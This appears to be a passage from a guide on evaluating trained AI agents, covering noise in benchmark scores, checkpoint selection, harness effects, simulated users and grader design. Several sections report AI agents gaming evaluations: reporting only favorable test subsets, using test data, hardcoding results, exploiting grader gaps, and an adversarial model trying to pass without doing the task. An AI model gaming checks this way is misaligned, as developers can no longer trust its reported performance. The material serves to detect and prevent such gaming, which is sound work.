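Nine runs of 500 tasks take 4,500 attempts per agent. A benchmark with 100 similar tasks would need about 44 runs, or 4,400 attempts, to detect the same 2-point gain. These estimates account only for random variation between attempts at the same task, so the comparison can show whether one agent is better on this set of tasks, but not on tasks in general.

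Comparing task by task also shows which tasks got worse. In the banking part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by 14.5 points. Milletarì and Kundu found that its success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Some of these changes are noise, but 46 were significant at the 95% level, compared with about five expected by chance. Their error of 1.2 points for the average gain seems to cover only random variation between attempts, so the error for new banking tasks would be larger. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also uses paired tests on repeated attempts to find individual tasks where an agent has become more or less consistent.

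More runs can't correct for a difference in setup. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested Together AI's agent ten times, in the harness it had trained with, its best run scored 37.0%, below the 42.2% average that Together AI had reported over 16 runs. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so it probably comes from some difference between the two setups. A fair comparison therefore requires running both agents in the same setup instead of taking one score from another group's report.

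### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers usually save several checkpoints during training and keep the one with the best validation score. That checkpoint's score reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose training has achieved nothing, and five checkpoints all have the same 42% success rate as the starting model. A developer tests each one once on the same 50 tasks. With the even split used above, luck in the attempts gives each score a standard deviation of

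√(0.5 × 0.42 × 0.58 / 50) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, which is 5.7 points. The developer would report a gain of nearly 6 points from training that did nothing. With 20 checkpoints the false gain would be about 9 points, and with five checkpoints and 500 tasks it would be 1.8.

Testing the chosen checkpoint again removes the advantage it got from lucky attempts. Testing it on new tasks also removes any advantage it got from happening to suit the validation tasks. Golubev and colleagues checked progress during training on 50 problems, but their final score comes from ten runs on all 500 problems in the benchmark, so a lucky result on the 50 should have little effect on it.

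Bao and colleagues chose checkpoints on one set of tasks and reported scores on another. τ²-bench had only 10 validation tasks. For the six 2-billion-parameter agents trained there with 40% of the customer's sentences hidden, the chosen checkpoints scored 7 to 21 points lower on the test than in validation. Selection probably explains some of this drop, but the test tasks may also have been harder. On ToolWOZ, with 30 validation tasks, three agents trained with GRPO from the original model scored higher on the test than in validation.

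### Repeated tests and repeated training runs

Together AI tested its trained model 16 times, and Golubev and colleagues tested theirs ten times. These tests show how well each model performs, but not whether the same training method would produce an equally good model again. Training results also vary by chance, for example because of which attempts the agent samples, and only repeating the training can measure that variation.

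Bao and colleagues tested one trained agent on τ²-bench three times. Its success rate was 46.1% in the first test and 37.3% in each of the other two. The first result had suggested a large lead over another agent, but that lead disappeared when they averaged the three.

They also repeated some of their training on ToolWOZ. The table shows scores from three separate training runs for each method, with 40% of the customer's sentences hidden.

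| Training method | Scores of the three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the original model | 69.1%, 71.8%, 75.2% | 72.0% |
| GRPO after fine-tuning on demonstrations | 55.8%, 62.0%, 69.6% | 62.5% |
| STAGPO after the same fine-tuning | 75.7%, 77.4%, 77.4% | 76.8% |

A developer who trained only once with the method in the second row could have reported anything from 55.8% to 69.6%.

Some of the spread within each row is test noise, because each score is based on only two attempts at each of 70 tasks. With an even split of variance, luck in those attempts alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The runs in the first row have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so they may differ little in real ability. In the second row, the standard deviation is 6.9 points, more than test noise is likely to explain.

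All three STAGPO runs beat all three GRPO runs that started from the same fine-tuned model. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, so the result is reasonable evidence for STAGPO on these tasks. With only one run of each method, STAGPO would come first half the time even if the methods were equally good, however often the developers tested the two resulting models.

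## How should a suite of tests for a trained agent be built?

Repeated attempts and training runs show whether a difference between two agents is larger than chance would explain, but not what caused it. An agent may score higher because it trained on similar tasks, its harness changed, or it found a gap in the grader. Developers can rule out many of these explanations by choosing suitable held-out tasks, comparison points, harness and grader when they build the suite.

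### What to hold out

A suite can hold out tasks, tools, whole environments or later dates. AppWorld has a normal test set of new tasks and a harder challenge set that includes apps the agent hasn't seen in training. Lamb and colleagues used the normal set for their main comparison of budget rewards. They then tested the agents on the challenge set and, without further training, on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks with different tools. The stronger budget rewards generally kept their advantage in both tests.

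The challenge set has both unfamiliar apps and harder tasks, so either could cause a lower score there. To separate the two effects, a developer needs easy tasks in new apps and hard tasks in familiar ones. ASTRA changes the tools and the kind of request, but the agent still acts by writing Python, so a gain there doesn't show that the agent could work through a different interface.

Using tasks with later dates also helps because the model may have already read the answers to older ones. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps collecting new programming tasks and marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes tasks older than the model's release. Golubev and colleagues trained on tasks from this collection but excluded those from May and June.

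| Test | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% | 27.6 points |
| May tasks | 14.5% | 22.5% | 35.0% | 20.5 points |
| June tasks | 14.6% | 21.0% | 31.7% | 17.1 points |

The gain is smaller on the newer tasks. This could be because the model's original training data included fixes for the older ones, but it could also be chance, since the published percentages imply only about 40 tasks per month. The gains on the monthly sets are still large enough to show that the agent got better at fixing bugs it hadn't seen.

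| Held out | A gain would show | It wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (AppWorld, normal) | The agent learned more than the answers to its training tasks | That it can use other tools |
| Tools (AppWorld, challenge) | It can use apps it never practiced with | That it can work through another interface |
| Environment (ASTRA) | Its skills carry over to another set of tools and requests | That they carry over to most environments |
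| Dates (SWE-rebench) | It can solve tasks whose published answers it hasn't read | That it can do a different kind of work |

### What to compare the agent with

Golubev and colleagues' scores also show why a suite needs to compare the trained agent with more than one earlier version of the model. Of the 27.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, 9.1 came from supervised training and 18.5 from reinforcement learning. The untrained model often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands, and the supervised stage addressed this. Without a score taken after that stage, a reader would credit reinforcement learning with teaching the format.

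The score of an agent that does nothing should serve as the baseline for other agents' scores. One such agent passed 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks. Running this test takes almost no compute because it needs no model. Developers should repair any task that the idle agent passes, or report it separately.

Each task needs a reference solution that passes the grader. If the solution fails, either the task or the grader is broken. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar rule in Agent4Sci, a set of 25 tasks on improving scientific prediction models. They included a task only after reproducing the published result within a set tolerance. This took considerable work, and for three of the 20 benchmarks they had to add a training pipeline that the original release lacked.

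Testing a grader with an agent that does nothing and with the reference solution exposes the most obvious violations of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, but a grader can pass both checks and still reject a correct solution that differs from the reference.

### Keeping the harness the same

Changing the harness can raise a model's score without any training. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on SWE-bench Verified in four coding harnesses. They then trained a separate copy in each harness with GRPO and retested it there. The last column gives the average training reward for the first ten steps and for the last ten, as the percentage of attempts that passed.

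| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points | 9.5% → 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points | 28.8% → 67.0% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points | 61.6% → 66.0% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points | 61.6% → 76.2% |

A developer who tested the original model in Codex and the trained one in Qwen Code would report a gain of 31.4 points. Switching harnesses accounts for 30.8 of those points and training for 0.6.

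Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tool formats, so the model may mostly have learned to operate Codex. They tested each copy of the model only in the harness it had trained in, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from learning to fix bugs. The reward also rose much more than the test score, by 38 points versus 5 in Claude Code. Part of the rise in reward may be due to differences between tasks, because training made a single pass through 293 tasks and the first and last steps covered different ones.

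Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured both effects in one experiment. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training and trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded attempts from four harnesses. One version computed advantages separately for each harness, and the other pooled the harnesses. Reinforcement learning raised the average SWE-bench Verified score across the four harnesses by 0.48 points in the first version and 0.77 in the second, and the interval for the larger gain included zero. The average score in the best harness was 7.13 points higher than in the worst. In a fifth harness, not used in training, the scores changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points.

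This experiment probably understates what training can do, because the model solved only 2% to 9% of tasks, depending on the harness, and learned from a fixed set of old attempts instead of making new ones. The 22.6-point gain in Codex shows that training can matter more than the choice between most harnesses.

The harness can also change which model scores higher. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran current models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, since the score counts one attempt per task, but a swing from five ahead to 19 behind is much harder to explain by luck. One likely cause is that Pi sets no default time limit on commands. Across two benchmarks, 34 Pi runs hung on their final command.

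Other comparisons find smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the same model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Both checkpoints should run in the same harness, with the same prompts and limits. Adding a second harness shows whether the agent has specialized to one harness. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model in a single harness and another copy in 18 variations of that harness.

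| Tested in | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 variations |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy's own harness | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| 18 unseen variations (average) | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 46.0% | 49.6% |

A suite that used only the original harness would have rated the two copies equal. Claude Code is a stricter test than the unseen variations, because those recombine parts that the second copy was trained on. The lead in Claude Code is only 3.6 points. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which training in one harness added 13.5 points in that harness but 3.3 and 4.6 points in two others.

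Developers should also finish adjusting the harness before they run the final test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a program that repeatedly revised a harness improved results on the tasks it used for revision, but did not significantly improve them on new tasks.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

In the pilot for Agent4Sci, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the original code and all the data. Agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting only a favorable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, or writing the final results into the code.

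In the final version, the working agent gets only training and validation data, and passes its code, trained model and logs to separate agents for scoring and auditing. The auditors flagged none of these runs. Zhong and colleagues had also fixed unclear metrics, data splits and scripts after the pilot, so the separation may not be the only reason. Hiding the test data does prevent some kinds of cheating that an auditor could only catch afterwards.

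Public leaderboards also have to guard against developers giving their agents improper help. Under the 2026 rules of Terminal-Bench, a submission must include the full record of every passing attempt, and a model reviews these records. An attempt that passed through a shortcut, such as finding the solution online, scores zero. If the developer altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about specific tasks, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission. It removed an agent submitted by OpenBlock Labs, the company in the earlier dispute over time limits, because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions. It also removed a QuantFlow agent whose setup contained copies of each task's tests, which the company said was an accident.

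A developer's own suite should keep the records of failed attempts as well, to help find correct work that the grader rejected.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before anyone uses the suite. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) does this with three models. One tries to pass without doing the task, another repairs the grader after each success, and the third attempts the task to check that real solutions still pass. A stronger model then tried exploits that other teams had reported. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a repair for one task protects the rest, whereas much of Terminal-Bench's grading is specific to each task.

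The honest attempts matter because a repaired grader can reject legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, the team saved compute by running only a stored reference solution instead of the third model. The repaired grader then rejected code written in a legitimate way that the reference didn't use. After any repair, developers need to regrade every checkpoint.

### Simulated users

In customer-service tests, the model that plays the customer can also distort the score. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in this role on 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them.

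Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people. The average gap was 8 points between separate groups of people, about 10 for GPT-4o and 17 for the newer GPT-5.1, so a more capable model does not always simulate customers more realistically.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Agents also served speakers of African American Vernacular English consistently worse than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that a test with one standard simulated customer would miss.

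*AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives a more favorable result. Reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies wrong. But a simulated customer can be unusually easy to serve even when each reply is plausible. The same agent completed 39.2% of tasks when GPT-4.1 simulated the user and 44.5% when GPT-5 did.

The suite should run both checkpoints with the same simulators, including at least one that neither trained with. A test with incomplete replies is also useful. When Bao and colleagues hid about 40% of the customer's sentences on τ²-bench, their trained 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 53.9% to 41.2% and the untrained model from 46.7% to 32.0%. The trained agent still scored higher, but its score with complete replies would poorly predict its performance with customers who leave things out. A small set of conversations with real people would help show how far off the simulated score is.

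### What a large suite costs

Each of these choices multiplies the number of attempts. With 200 tasks, four attempts at each, two checkpoints, two turn limits and two harnesses, a developer needs 6,400 attempts. Li and colleagues paid $4.66 per task for GPT-6 Astra in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also scored lower. The 6,400 attempts would cost about $30,000 at the first price and $128,000 at the second. Research tasks can cost far more. Agent4Sci gives each run eight GPUs for up to 12 hours, so running each of its 25 tasks once takes up to 2,400 GPU-hours.

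The developer doesn't have to test every combination equally. Running each task four times in the main setup takes 1,600 attempts for the two checkpoints. Running each task once at the second turn limit and once in the second harness adds 800, for a total of 2,400. This design can't show whether the effect of the turn limit depends on the harness, but it answers the main questions with less than half the attempts needed to test every combination equally. A small fixed subset, like the 50 problems that Golubev and colleagues used, is enough for routine checks during training.

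### A worked report on two invented checkpoints

The agents and results in this example are invented. A developer has trained two office agents, A and B, from the same supervised model with different rewards. The main test has 200 held-out tasks, and each agent gets four attempts per task, with a limit of 30 turns per attempt. The grader checks whatever work exists when an attempt ends, and reviewers examine every passing attempt without knowing which agent produced it. All reference solutions pass, and an agent that does nothing passes two of the 200 tasks. "Completed" means that the attempt passed and the reviewers found no shortcut.

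| Line of the report | A | B | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, last ten steps | 0.81 | 0.72 | A earns more on the training tasks |
| Passed by the grader | 392 of 800 (49%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | B satisfies the grader more often on new tasks |
| Passes that used a shortcut | 56 | 16 | A relies more on gaps in the grader |
| Completed | 336 (42%) | 424 (53%) | B gets more of the new tasks done |
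| Cut off at 30 turns | 32 (4%) | 120 (15%) | A stops by itself more reliably |
| Completed but cut off | 8 | 40 | B sometimes finishes the work and doesn't stop |
| Completed with a 10-turn limit | 70 of 200 (35%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | Neither is clearly better under a tight limit |
| Completed in a second harness | 72 of 200 (36%) | 94 of 200 (47%) | B's lead doesn't depend on the training harness |
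| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $0.60 | B uses more computing |
| Cost per completed attempt | $0.95 | $1.13 | B's extra successes don't fully offset its higher cost |

B leads by 11 points in completed attempts, with a standard error of 2.6 points when the developer compares the checkpoints task by task. If every cut-off attempt counted as a failure, B would still lead 48% to 41%, so its lead doesn't depend on how those attempts are scored. Reviewers also read 50 failed attempts from each checkpoint and found one correct result in each sample, so an overly strict grader is unlikely to explain the gap.

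The supervised model completed 38% of attempts under the same review. A's gain over it is 4 points, with a similar standard error, so the developer can't claim that reinforcement learning improved A's completion rate, even though A's reward rose throughout training. B's gain of 15 points supports that claim for B. Each checkpoint comes from a single training run, so the results don't establish that training with B's reward again would produce the better agent.

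With the 10-turn limit, A leads by 4 points, but the standard error is 3.6 points because each task had only one attempt. A developer whose users need quick results should run more attempts at that limit before choosing. With 30 turns, B completed 88 more attempts than A for an extra $160, or about $1.82 per additional success. B is the better choice at that limit if a completed task is worth more than $1.82 and the harness can safely stop an agent that keeps working after finishing the task.
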